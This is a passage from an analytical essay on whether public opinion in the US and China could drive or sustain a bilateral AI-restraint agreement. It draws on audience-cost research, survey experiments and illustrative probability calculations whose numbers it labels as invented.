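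Officials also don't seem to have presented the talks as a response to voters. Before the New York meetings, Bessent said that the United States was open to discussions on "avoiding shared risks" and on keeping the two countries' AI systems from splitting apart. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, also note that the administration had "flatly rejected" calls from the industry to slow down. Officials seldom admit to conducting diplomacy for votes, so their silence is weak evidence. Trump's failure to use the channel to reassure the public is stronger evidence. Four days after the White House announced the channel, he was still saying at his lunch with the company heads that he hadn't wanted to work with China.

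The "minimum guardrails" may not have been a response to the election, even though they came 16 days after Republicans lost Congress. The two leaders had confirmed in September that they would meet in November, as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported, and the dialogue was already due to meet by then. In an interview released five days after the vote, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" but added that he didn't want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. He had said much the same in Ireland in September, before the election.

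Electoral pressure is easier to see in Trump's request in Shenzhen that Xi "do more for our farmers". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, who thought both sides might want to start with something relatively easy and that a farm deal could help Trump politically after the midterm losses, particularly in agricultural states. Farmers are a small, organized group with specific demands of China, whereas the far more numerous people who worry about AI disagree about what they want.

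### The rival explanations

Fear of security incidents best explains what the agreements contain. The White House had already blocked two Anthropic models in June over cybersecurity, and the United States proposed alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also cited the growing number of incidents involving advanced AI as a reason to talk. Chen said before the Washington summit that the two sides might discuss how to stop criminals and other non-state groups from using AI to attack banks or infrastructure, "which neither country wants to see". An alert system and shared testing methods are sensible responses to that fear, but they do little for voters who want AI to slow down.

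Trade bargaining may explain the schedule. Bessent and Greer led the talks on AI as well as those on tariffs and rare earths, and leaders need something to announce at a summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes a September meeting without major breakthroughs, so an AI agreement that required few concessions would have been welcome. But if Trump were trading restraint on AI for economic favors, or Xi were demanding access to chips in return for cooperation, the chip controls should have been part of the deal. Both sides left them out in September, and Washington tightened them in November.

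Xi's aims help explain why China accepted. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA said that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of advanced models (Forlini 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). That can't be the whole explanation, since the Americans proposed the alert system and Beijing hadn't said a day later whether it would accept. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said that Washington wanted the summit because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If they are right, a larger American lead in the race would make talks less likely.

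Company heads pressed for an agreement too. Sam Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for one. Amodei wanted a "speed limit" on AI development, or at least a promise not to use AI to make biological weapons. They got neither, and Trump told an audience by phone that "whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress." Amodei had also repeated his view that America should not sell China advanced chips, which, unlike his other proposals, would restrain only China. The administration did tighten those sales, though it may have been reacting to a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned.

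All this makes the talks poor evidence that the public influenced Trump, because they would probably have happened anyway. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that voters' worry was or wasn't shaping his policy toward China. Suppose also that the two countries had an 80% chance of agreeing on an incident channel if it was, and a 70% chance if it wasn't. After hearing about the channel, that person should raise their estimate only from 50% to 53%:

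0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.53

A joint limit on training powerful models would be much stronger evidence of public influence. If a limit had a 10% chance with such influence and a 1% chance without it, the estimated probability that the public has influence should rise to 91%. These probabilities are invented, but the same reasoning shows why the talks don't prove that the public has no influence. Under these assumptions, talks would fail to produce a limit nine times out of ten even if voters mattered.

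### Domestic rules and restraint between states

Voters have been most successful at stopping things. They rejected data centers and helped keep states free to regulate AI. Proposals are fairly easy to block in American government because they need many people's consent and can fail at any stage. Mutual restraint requires new action, so the same system makes it harder to achieve.

People who want domestic rules can also try many governments. If Congress does nothing, they can go to California, and if the governor vetoes a bill, they can try again or elect a new one. Because large AI companies operate nationally, one state's law can affect how they behave everywhere. But only the federal government can make an agreement with China, and the president controls the negotiations. Congress can hold hearings, pass resolutions and refuse to fund programs, but it can't make Trump offer Xi a slowdown.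 Even a president who wanted one would need Xi's consent, and American voters can't pressure Xi.

Domestic laws could make an international agreement easier to reach. If Congress required safety tests before the release of powerful models, the president could ask China to match a rule that American companies already followed, and the dialogue on testing methods would have something specific to discuss. Some of the strongest insiders would also have a reason to lobby for China to adopt the tests, because their own companies would have to take them anyway.

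Christopher Wlezien's thermostat model implies that new laws might also weaken public demand for restraint. Voters who hear that Congress has regulated AI may worry less, even if the law only requires companies to publish documents and the race with China continues at the same speed.

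## Would voters punish a leader who breaks an AI agreement, or one who signs it?

American voters could help an AI agreement last if they were likely to punish a president who broke it, because China's leaders would then have a reason to believe his promise. But they could also prevent an agreement if they were likely to punish a president for signing it. Political scientists have studied both kinds of punishment, mostly by asking people about imaginary wars.

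### Why a public promise can be believable

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) used audience costs to explain how a leader can make a credible threat. Any leader can claim to be willing to fight, so a rival learns little from the claim. A public threat is more believable because people at home will punish the leader if it turns out to be empty.

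Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a president would lose 8 points of popularity by going to war and 3 by letting a rival seize a neighboring country. He would rather do nothing, so a private threat would be a bluff. But if he makes the threat in public and then does nothing, he would lose another 10 points for breaking his word, or 13 in total, so he would rather fight. A rival who understands American politics can work this out and may decide not to invade.

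In James Fearon's model, each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers a domestic penalty, called audience costs, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. The leader with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. Fearon thought this should help democracies signal their intentions. But Slantchev (2012) points out in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* that the model itself doesn't connect audience costs to democracy. Fearon added that connection as a "plausible working hypothesis".

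In an AI agreement, a president would promise to hold back instead of threatening to act. If voters would punish him for breaking that promise, China would have less to fear from making its own promise.

### When a leader would keep the promise

A simple inequality adapts the theory to an agreement. A leader who cares only about the political consequences will keep the promise when

p × C > G

where p is the chance that voters find out about a violation, C is the political cost if they do, and G is the gain from cheating. All the numbers in the table are invented. It measures costs and gains in points of approval, so a gain of 4 means that the leader would give up 4 points to get the advantage.

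| Violation | Chance that voters find out | Political cost if they do | Expected cost | Gain from cheating | Leader's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a banned data center | 90% | 10 | 9 | 4 | Keep the promise |
| Secretly training a model above the agreed limit | 10% | 10 | 1 | 4 | Cheat |
| The same secret training, with inspections | 60% | 10 | 6 | 4 | Keep the promise |

Voters would be equally angry about all three violations, but their anger deters only those they are likely to discover. With these numbers, the leader keeps the promise if the chance of discovery is above 40%. To be deterred from secret training without inspections, the leader would have to stand to lose more than 40 points of approval, which is more than Trump's entire approval rating of 31% in late September.

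Inspectors can catch a violation without voters hearing of it. Suppose inspectors detect 80% of violations, the governments let half of those findings become public, and half of the published findings reach voters in a form they understand. Voters would then learn of only 20% of violations, and the leader would cheat. Secret inspection results may still help China decide whether to stay in the agreement, but they don't help American voters enforce it.

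Several political scientists think this flow of information is a weak point in the theory. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum, 2010) argues that audience costs require a free press, because people otherwise have no reliable way to learn how a leader's foreign policy turned out. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev, 2006) considers what voters can learn from politicians and the media. Opposition politicians have a motive to expose cheating, but voters know they also have a motive to exaggerate it. The media may be biased or get the story wrong.

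An AI agreement would raise a problem that nuclear treaties mostly avoided. Governments own nuclear missiles, but companies train the most powerful AI models. If an American company exceeded a limit, the president could claim he hadn't known, and voters would have to decide whether to believe him.

Verification can also reduce the gain from cheating. A president may want to break the limit mainly because he suspects that China is breaking it too. If inspections convinced him that China was complying, his gain might fall from 4 points to 1, and a 20% chance of discovery would then deter him. China could also punish a violation by leaving the agreement, even if American voters never heard about it.

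### How much voters dislike a broken promise

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) tested whether C is large, using survey experiments that described a foreign country invading its neighbor. In one version the American president stayed out, and in another he threatened to send troops and then didn't. The United States did not fight in either version, so a difference in approval should show what voters thought of the empty threat.

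The empty threat lowered approval by 16 points, according to *Backing Out or Backing In?* by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, who later adapted the experiment. When Michael Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72% answered that the president had said one thing and done another. The penalty was larger if the president had escalated further before backing down, and it was especially clear among politically active people, who are the most likely to influence policy.

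But Tomz's two presidents differed in more than consistency, because only one had threatened war. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argued that some people punish the threat itself, and they call this penalty a belligerence cost. If it hypothetically accounted for 6 of the 16 points, only 10 would be due to breaking the threat. Their experiment separated the two penalties and suggested that earlier experiments may have exaggerated how much people care about inconsistency. The balance between the penalties also depended considerably on who the leader's supporters were. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) also questions whether the earlier experiments show that voters punish leaders for damaging the country's reputation.

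A leader has to weigh the support lost by breaking a commitment against the support lost by keeping it. Tomz did not compare how much support leaders lose by backing down with how much they lose by going to war, so Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, ran two large experiments that measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. The same comparison is needed for an AI agreement, because a president who kept it would also lose support if voters came to believe that China was pulling ahead while America complied.

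Trade agreements resemble an AI agreement more closely than threats of war do, because in both, each government accepts limits on its own policy in return for limits on the other's. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) tested whether Americans cared that their leader had broken a trade agreement. Learning about the broken agreement mattered mainly to people with no opinion on trade, while people who already favored or opposed trade restrictions reacted little.

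If AI is similar, voters who want to race would forgive a president who broke an agreement in order to race. Voters who want restraint would be angry, but they would have been almost as angry if he had raced without signing one. The promise would add pressure mainly through undecided voters, who may also be the least likely to hear that he broke it.

### Promises to hold back

Most audience-cost experiments test threats to act, but an AI agreement is a promise not to act. Jack Levy and his colleagues tested both in 2014 on 2,226 people they recruited online. Some read about a president who threatened to send troops and then didn't, and others about one who said the country would stay out and then sent them. The table compares each with a president who took the same action without contradicting himself.

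| What the inconsistent president did | Approval of the consistent president | Approval of the inconsistent one | Approval if new information prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened to fight, then stayed out | 51% | 29% | 65% |
| Promised to stay out, then fought | 53% | 41% | 51% |

The president lost 12 points for breaking the promise to stay out, compared with 22 for dropping the threat. The 12-point figure may be too high, because *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in summer 2021 and again found a penalty for the empty threat, but none for breaking the promise to stay out. Voters could therefore punish a leader only slightly for breaking an AI agreement, even if everyone heard about it.

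One possible reason is that people treat a promise to stay out as a statement about the present. Levy and colleagues suspect that many of their respondents mentally added "at this time" to the promise. An agreement that ran until a stated year and set a numerical limit on training would be harder to read that way.

The last column of the table shows how much a good excuse helps a leader who changes course. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz introduced this test in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). In their experiment, 33% approved of a president who never got involved, and 39% approved of one who threatened to, then backed down because of new information. That difference could be due to chance, but in the later experiment the president who changed his mind was clearly more popular than the one who stayed out all along. New information removed nearly all of the penalty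 for the president who broke a promise to stay out.

A president who wanted to leave an AI agreement could claim to have learned that China was cheating. If voters believed him, he might lose only 2 points in the invented example instead of 10. Even a violation with a 90% chance of discovery would then have an expected loss of only 1.8 points, less than the 4 points he would gain, so he could cheat openly. Verification also matters because inspectors who reported that China was complying would make the excuse much harder to believe.

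These experiments probably make excuses look more effective than they are. Respondents read in the story that the president had received new information and that military experts agreed with his decision. A real president would have to persuade people of both while his opponents disputed them.

Also, the 12-point penalty was a drop in approval of how the president had handled one crisis, not a drop in votes. If a tenth of the people who disapproved for that reason changed their vote, he would lose about 1 point in an election. Since voters give AI so little weight, even a tenth may be too high.

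### The missing historical cases

If audience costs matter as much as Fearon thought, they should appear in real crises. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for them in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. When voters did punish a leader for backing down, they had usually wanted a tough policy before he made the threat.

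Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard explain that leaders rarely make threats clear enough for voters to hold them to. President Eisenhower's administration, for example, promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". A leader who makes a threat this vague can always claim that it didn't cover a particular event. Voters also care more about whether a policy is wise than whether it matches an earlier speech, and they worry about national honor whether or not their leader has threatened anyone. Authoritarian rivals, meanwhile, don't seem to follow American domestic politics the way the theory requires.

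Leaders face the same temptation to be vague in AI diplomacy. November's guardrails don't define "major" military operations, so a voter could hardly tell whether Trump had broken them. Leaders who want to keep their options open will probably prefer vague agreements, which are the hardest for voters to enforce.

Leaders may also avoid public commitments. In *Going Private*, Baum (2004) argues that presidents often give up the extra credibility of a public commitment, especially when the strategic stakes are modest. A private understanding with Xi about AI might be easier to reach than a public one, but voters couldn't punish a president for breaking a promise they didn't know about.

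The historian Marc Trachtenberg was similarly sceptical in *Audience Costs* (2012), which studied older crises between great powers as well as more recent ones. He argued that democratic leaders avoid making commitments that are hard to back out of, that rivals pay little attention when they do make them, and that other factors better explain how the crises ended.

In his reply, Slantchev found two of these claims hard to reconcile. Leaders have no need to avoid public commitments that don't bind them, but if they avoid commitments because they do bind, rivals ought to notice. He also found evidence for the theory in Trachtenberg's own cases. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, Germany's foreign secretary stirred up nationalist feeling against France, and the government then suffered major political damage for accepting what Germans saw as a humiliation.

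The two sides can read the same case differently. In 1898 Britain and France both claimed Fashoda, a post on the upper Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his hard-line letters to France, after which he could make almost no concessions. Branislav Slantchev takes this as evidence that going public can bind a leader. Snyder and Borghard had pointed out a year earlier that the British public was already furious, and cabinet members were pressing Salisbury to stand firm, before he published anything. If so, conceding would have hurt him politically even without a public commitment.

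Audience costs may also be hardest to observe when they work best. A leader who expects a large penalty for breaking a commitment will either keep it or never make it, so historians will mostly find cases in which the penalty was small. Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, add that leaders have little reason to write down that they are using voters to strengthen their position, so a lack of documents is weak evidence against audience costs. Snyder and Borghard only partly accept the argument about missing cases, because leaders do sometimes back down, and historians can observe what happens to them.

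A third approach estimates audience costs from real disputes. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) does this with a game-theoretic model and finds that a free press matters. This avoids the artificial setting of a survey, but the estimates depend on how well the model describes the way leaders decide.

The experiments are good evidence that many people dislike an empty threat when they read about one in a survey, and the histories are reasonable evidence that this dislike rarely decides what leaders do. Both could be true because, as Snyder and Borghard suggest, a survey makes the broken commitment much more noticeable than the news usually does.

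### The price of signing

Audience costs can also work against restraint. A president who has promised to win the AI race breaks that promise if he agrees to slow down. This is more like dropping a threat to fight than breaking a promise to stay out of a conflict, and dropping a threat drew the larger penalty in the 2014 experiment. But racing for a technological lead is not a threat to fight, so the 22-point figure can't be applied directly to AI.

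Voters might punish some leaders more than others for signing an AI agreement. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks used survey experiments to test the saying that only Nixon could go to China. They found that hawks were better placed than doves to seek peace with an enemy. People had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they saw the hawk as more moderate for doing so. The hawk kept this advantage even if the effort failed.

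Some invented numbers show why a voter might reasonably trust a hawk's agreement more. Suppose that half of all possible agreements with China would be good for the United States and half would be bad. A dove would sign 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones, and a hawk would sign 50% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. A voter who knows nothing about AI can then judge the agreement by who signed it:

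- If a dove signed: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% chance that it is good
- If a hawk signed: 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 91% chance that it is good

The hawk's signature is more convincing because, in this example, the hawk would sign fewer than 28% of all possible agreements, while the dove would sign 75%. So a hawkish president could most easily persuade voters to support an AI agreement, but is also the least likely to want one.

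A dove can still get an agreement approved but, as with decisions about war, has to make concessions to hawks to win their support. *The Ratification Premium* (2018), a study of arms control by Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz, argues that these concessions are larger than those a hawk would have to make. In 2010, Barack Obama's administration planned to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the nuclear weapons complex while it sought votes for New START, a treaty with Russia that limited long-range nuclear weapons. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favor.

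Funding new nuclear laboratories and factories did not break New START's limits on deployed weapons. A similar concession could do more damage to an AI agreement. If the agreement covered only civilian models and hawks demanded more money for military AI in return for their support, the president might win approval for the agreement by speeding up military AI development.

A leader should also be more willing to lose political support over an agreement if he expects it to last. In Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's model, a country may accept a large audience cost for backing down today if it expects a stable peace afterwards, but not if it expects the peace to be brief. A president who thinks China will cheat within a year has little reason to give up political support for a deal. Verification could therefore make him more willing to sign as well as more likely to comply.

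### From "hoax" to guardrails

Trump called warnings about AI a hoax in September 2026 and agreed to guardrails with Xi in November. Many voters may not have seen this as a reversal, in which case they would not punish him for inconsistency. Most Republicans in the mid-September survey did not realize that he put innovation ahead of safety, and he had spoken of guardrails the day before the "hoax" post.

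Trump's supporters would not necessarily forgive him if they did notice. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) reports an experiment, run between his first election and his inauguration, in which he made an international threat and then backed down. Republicans and Democrats punished him equally. But he reduced the penalty by saying that backing down was "in America's interest", and even Democrats accepted this.

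Trump could easily use that justification for an AI agreement. He could say that guardrails protect Americans from dangerous Chinese models, which is close to what his officials already say. Citing new information would be more awkward, because company heads had already given him many of the relevant warnings and he dismissed them. A serious cyberattack would give him a better reason to change course, since he could say it happened after he spoke.

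Republican voters' own preferences also make a large penalty for Trump unlikely. About half of them already thought AI was developing too fast, so many of them would welcome some restraint. Trump also has the hawk's advantage, since few people would suspect him of signing a deal because he worries too much about AI. Voters would probably punish him very little for modest guardrails, but they might punish him more for a real slowdown, which would be harder to reconcile with "whoever wins AI wins", particularly if they thought China was ahead. If he refuses a slowdown, the reason seems more likely to be his own beliefs or the insiders around him than fear of Republican voters.

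Voters would have much less power to make him keep an agreement. He can't run for president again, and Snyder and Borghard note that a leader in his last term may not care whether voters punish him. He would still have reasons to protect his party and his influence in Congress, but they are weaker than the fear of losing his job. If he abandoned the agreement, he could say that China had cheated and that he had been right about the race. Supporters who had opposed the agreement would have no reason to complain.

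The hawk's advantage in signing an agreement could become a disadvantage in leaving it. A dove who accuses China of cheating gives up a policy the dove wanted, so voters have some reason to believe the accusation. A hawk might make the same accusation whether or not China had cheated. None of the studies above tested this, but it follows from the reasoning that makes a hawk's signature convincing. If voters reasoned this way, they would doubt the accusation more from Trump than from a Democratic president, at least if they didn't already share Trump's view of China.

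An agreement might also have to survive a president who never promised to keep it. Audience costs fall on leaders who break their own word, and a successor who campaigned against the agreement would be keeping a promise by leaving it. The AI dialogue that Biden's officials began in Geneva ended after Trump returned to office, with no obvious political harm to him. A new president would find it harder to drop a treaty the Senate had approved or a limit Congress had written into law. But either would need far more support at the start than a statement by two leaders, and a dovish president would have to give up more to get it.

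## Can restraint be mutual if public pressure is weaker in China?

If American voters made their government slow AI down and China's government faced no similar pressure, the United States might slow down alone. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control but can't unless China does too, and China won't.

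China could slow down even if public pressure there is weak, since Xi Jinping could want restraint for his own reasons. Whether restraint is mutual also depends on what American voters ask for. If they demanded a slowdown regardless of what China did, the United States could end up slowing down alone. If they wanted restraint only if China joined, the United States could speed up again as soon as China refused.

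Some Chinese people who fear AI also argue that they can't stop while their rivals continue. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Beijing dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a viral post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who expects AI to match his work within a year. Liu wrote that if he stopped, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

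Restraint can be mutual even if public pressure is weaker in China. Each leader has to expect to lose more by cheating than he gains, but the losses can come from different sources. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, in points of political loss. In this example, inspections double the loss that the Chinese leader expects from an American response, because they make the United States more likely to detect cheating.

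| | American leader | Chinese leader, no inspections | Chinese leader, with inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at home | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss from the rival's response | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total expected loss | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Gain from cheating | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Better choice | Keep the agreement | Cheat | Keep the agreement |

The less pressure Xi faces at home, the more an agreement depends on inspections and on a US response he would want to avoid.

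### Who can punish a leader without elections

Chinese citizens can't vote Xi out, but senior officials might be able to remove or weaken him. In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Jessica Weeks argued that authoritarian leaders can face audience costs, meaning punishment at home for backing down from a threat. For this to happen, domestic groups must be able and willing to act together against the leader, they must dislike it when he backs down, and foreigners must be able to see that he risks punishment. In a single-party state, these groups are mostly regime elites. Weeks found that countries were about as likely to resist a military threat from a single-party state as from a democracy. Threats from "personalist" regimes were less convincing, because their rulers can stop elites from coordinating.

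China may have moved toward the personalist type since Weeks published her article, when its leaders were retiring on a fairly regular schedule. Xi has since ended presidential term limits and filled the top posts with allies. If officials can no longer act together against him, then under her theory, the United States has less reason to trust his promises. Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials still can, and this uncertainty also makes his promises less credible, because foreigners have to be able to see the risk he runs by breaking them.

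These officials would also have to want China to keep an AI agreement. If they think AI is essential to China's power, they might punish Xi for signing one and let him break it without penalty.

Ordinary people in China can pressure the government by threatening disorder. In late November 2022, protests against strict Covid controls broke out in many cities, and the government dropped most of the controls within weeks. The protests may not have been decisive, since the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering.

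In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, Weiss (2013) explains how nationalist protests can matter in foreign policy. These protests could turn against the government and are risky to repress, so foreigners can learn how willing the government is to compromise from whether it allows them. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the authorities let crowds besiege the American embassy in Beijing, which showed that concessions would be politically damaging at home. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001, the authorities prevented protests, which suggested that they wanted a settlement.

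Online anger may have a similar effect. Chubb (2026) argues in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* that a wave of online anger in 2012 helped China deter the Philippines from resisting the seizure of Scarborough Shoal, in the South China Sea. The anger drew attention to China's threats, and the government's visible control over it reassured foreigners that China would act only if they resisted.

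Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that Beijing has invoked popular nationalism in disputes from the South China Sea to the Indian border. In all these disputes, public anger helped China stand firm. Beijing could use anger about American chip controls in the same way, by claiming that its people wouldn't accept limits on AI. Foreign governments have reason to be suspicious of such a claim, because a government that censors the internet can influence how angry its people appear.

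Public anger in China is at least partly real. Marginal Revolution's *China five surveys of the day* (2018) reproduces the abstract of a study that found Chinese attitudes more hawkish than dovish, with younger people possibly more hawkish than their elders. Another study, summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative, found no sign of rising nationalism among Beijing residents between 1998 and 2015. Both findings can be right, because opinion can be hawkish without becoming more so.

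A Chinese movement for AI restraint would have a much harder time than a nationalist one. Research from 2013 on the Chinese internet found that censors tolerated even explicit criticism of leaders but removed posts that could lead to mass protest. The American anti-nuclear movements that Jeffrey Knopf studied depended on organizing such protests.

### Do Chinese citizens care about broken promises?

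*Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li 2018) reports experiments that Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen ran on 5,375 Chinese adults. In 2014 they repeated Michael Tomz's American experiment, with China as the country that either stayed out of a foreign war or threatened to step in and then didn't. The empty threat raised disapproval of the government by 12 percentage points, compared with 16 in Tomz's experiment.

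Disapproval rose less than in the United States when China escalated before backing down. If Chinese soldiers had died before China backed down, disapproval rose by 13 points, compared with 32 in Tomz's study. Li and Chen conclude that Chinese leaders may have more room for maneuver than leaders of democracies.

Their 2015 experiment is closer to an AI agreement. They told 2,114 people about a United Nations peacekeeping mission that China either stayed out of, joined, or promised to join and then abandoned. The table compares the other courses of action with staying out from the start.

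| What China did | Change in disapproval | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|
| Promised peacekeepers and sent them | No change | +1 point |
| Promised peacekeepers but never sent them | +7 points | −9 points |
| Sent peacekeepers, then withdrew them | +10 points | −11 points |

When Li and Chen asked people why they disapproved of the broken promise to send peacekeepers, 62% of those who gave a usable answer mentioned damage to China's reputation. In the whole sample, 78% said that countries must honor their commitments. But sending peacekeepers is a promise to act, while AI restraint would be a promise to hold back. Americans punished leaders less for breaking a promise to hold back than for making an empty threat, or did not punish them at all, and nobody seems to have tested such a promise in China.

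In the experiments based on Tomz's, Li and Chen also compared Communist Party members with non-members. Backing down raised disapproval by 6 points among members and 11 among non-members, which seems to count against the idea that insiders hold Chinese leaders to account. But the sample included so few members that the margin of error on the 5-point difference is about 10 points. And hardly any of the Party's roughly 100 million members could help remove a leader.

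Disapproval matters to the government only if officials hear about it. Just over half of those who disapproved in the first survey said they would forward relevant posts online, 23% said they would write their own, and 24% said they would do nothing. Saying in a survey that you would post is much easier than doing it, especially if censors are deleting the posts. The samples also came from an online panel whose members were younger, better educated and more urban than the population as a whole.

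### How Chinese leaders can back down

Chinese leaders can reduce public disapproval of a compromise through what they say about it and the dispute. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China about territorial disputes, one with an imaginary crisis and one that reminded people of recent events. People disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that turned out to be empty. Approval of restraint also rose when the government presented it as a step toward future success or appealed to memories of past foreign injustice.

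In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) looked for other ways to make concessions acceptable. In a 2015 experiment, they described a conflict between China and Japan and varied the circumstances in which the Chinese leader backed down.

| How the leader backed down | Approval compared with backing down alone |
|---|---|
| Threatened economic sanctions instead of force | Higher |
| Said that China is a peaceful nation | Higher |
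| Cited the cost of conflict to China's development | Higher |
| Accepted United Nations mediation | Higher |
| Gave way to American military threats | Lower, especially among nationalists and hawks |

If AI is similar, Xi could more easily sell an agreement as protecting China's development, or as the result of talks at the United Nations, than as a concession to Washington. American pressure might then make a deal harder for him to sign. It did not help that the Commerce Department tightened chip controls three days before the November summit, though chip controls are far less frightening than a military threat.

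These experiments suggest that the Chinese public is unlikely to block an agreement that Xi wants, because he can choose the argument for it and censor much of the opposition. But the same control makes it less likely that the public would push him into an agreement or make him keep it.

### What Chinese people think about AI

Surveys of Chinese opinion on AI are scarce. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the country's two most prestigious, in April 2024. The table shows their answers to five of the questions.

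| Question | Yes or agree | Neutral or unsure | No or disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months? | 35% | 21% | 43% |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 12% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the US | 26% | 14% | 61% |
| Worried that AI could threaten the human race? | 17% | 19% | 64% |

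In a YouGov poll the year before, around 60% of Americans had supported a similar pause. The students were less worried and less willing to stop, but most of them thought safe AI required cooperation with the United States. About a third supported a pause, and because the question was about a "worldwide" pause, it comes close to measuring support for mutual restraint. The survey is now old, and these students were hardly typical of China even then.

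In a larger and more recent survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg questioned 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. They then asked people to choose between hypothetical proposals that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

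Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. In China the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People in five of the countries preferred international to national regulation, but Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. So the two publics whose governments matter most for restraint were the least interested in international rules. The proposals didn't mention a deal between the United States and China or say whether a rival would comply, so the results don't show that either public opposes such a deal.

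Support for regulation in China may also have little to do with slowing AI down. Chinese regulation covers rumors and fake videos as well as dangerous models, and the students' greatest concern was surveillance and loss of privacy.

### Fear of AI and support for military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots*, the survey that linked fear of AI to more support for its military use, had 9,000 respondents, 1,000 of them in China. Andreas Jungherr and colleagues ran it in January 2026 and asked about uses ranging from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

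With other views and characteristics held constant, each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived AI risk was associated with 0.10 points more support for these uses, so someone at the top of the scale would be expected to score about 0.6 points higher than someone at the bottom. The association was much stronger for perceived benefits, at 0.45 points for each point on the scale, and somewhat stronger for hawkishness, at 0.17.

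These figures combine all nine countries. The link between risk and support was fairly similar across countries, so it probably exists in China too. Support for military AI was higher in China and Taiwan than in the European countries.

People who fear AI may want their own military to have it because they think it is powerful. If so, a warning about AI that reached the Chinese public could increase support for an arms race. But fear and support may also appear linked because some people tend to give high answers on any scale. That would help explain why people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI, which the researchers didn't expect. An experiment that gave a warning to some people and not others could distinguish between these explanations.

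In every country, systems that kill without human intervention were the least popular use. The rule Trump and Xi announced in November, that humans must take part in major military operations, therefore fits public opinion in both countries. Limits on other military uses might have less support.

### What people may not tell a pollster

Chinese respondents may give answers they think the government wants. Carter, Carter and Schick tested this in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* with list experiments, which estimate how many people hold a sensitive view without requiring any of them to reveal it. People in one group see a list of harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in another group see the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% of people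 must agree with the sensitive one.

When asked directly, over 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party, but the list experiments put support at 50% to 70%. Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, cites contrary evidence from Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, who used a test of automatic associations and found that people trusted the government about as much as they said they did. Such a test could pick up the effects of years of favorable news as well as considered trust, so it doesn't settle the matter.

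Questions about AI are probably less sensitive than questions about the Party, but they are still political. The students' answers on regulation and cooperation with the United States matched the government's position. Nick Corvino and Boshen Li also had to collect the students' WeChat IDs to pay them. Saying that AI is developing too fast could also sound like criticism of a national priority. Even Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, cut short a remark about communism because he worried it wouldn't get past the censors.

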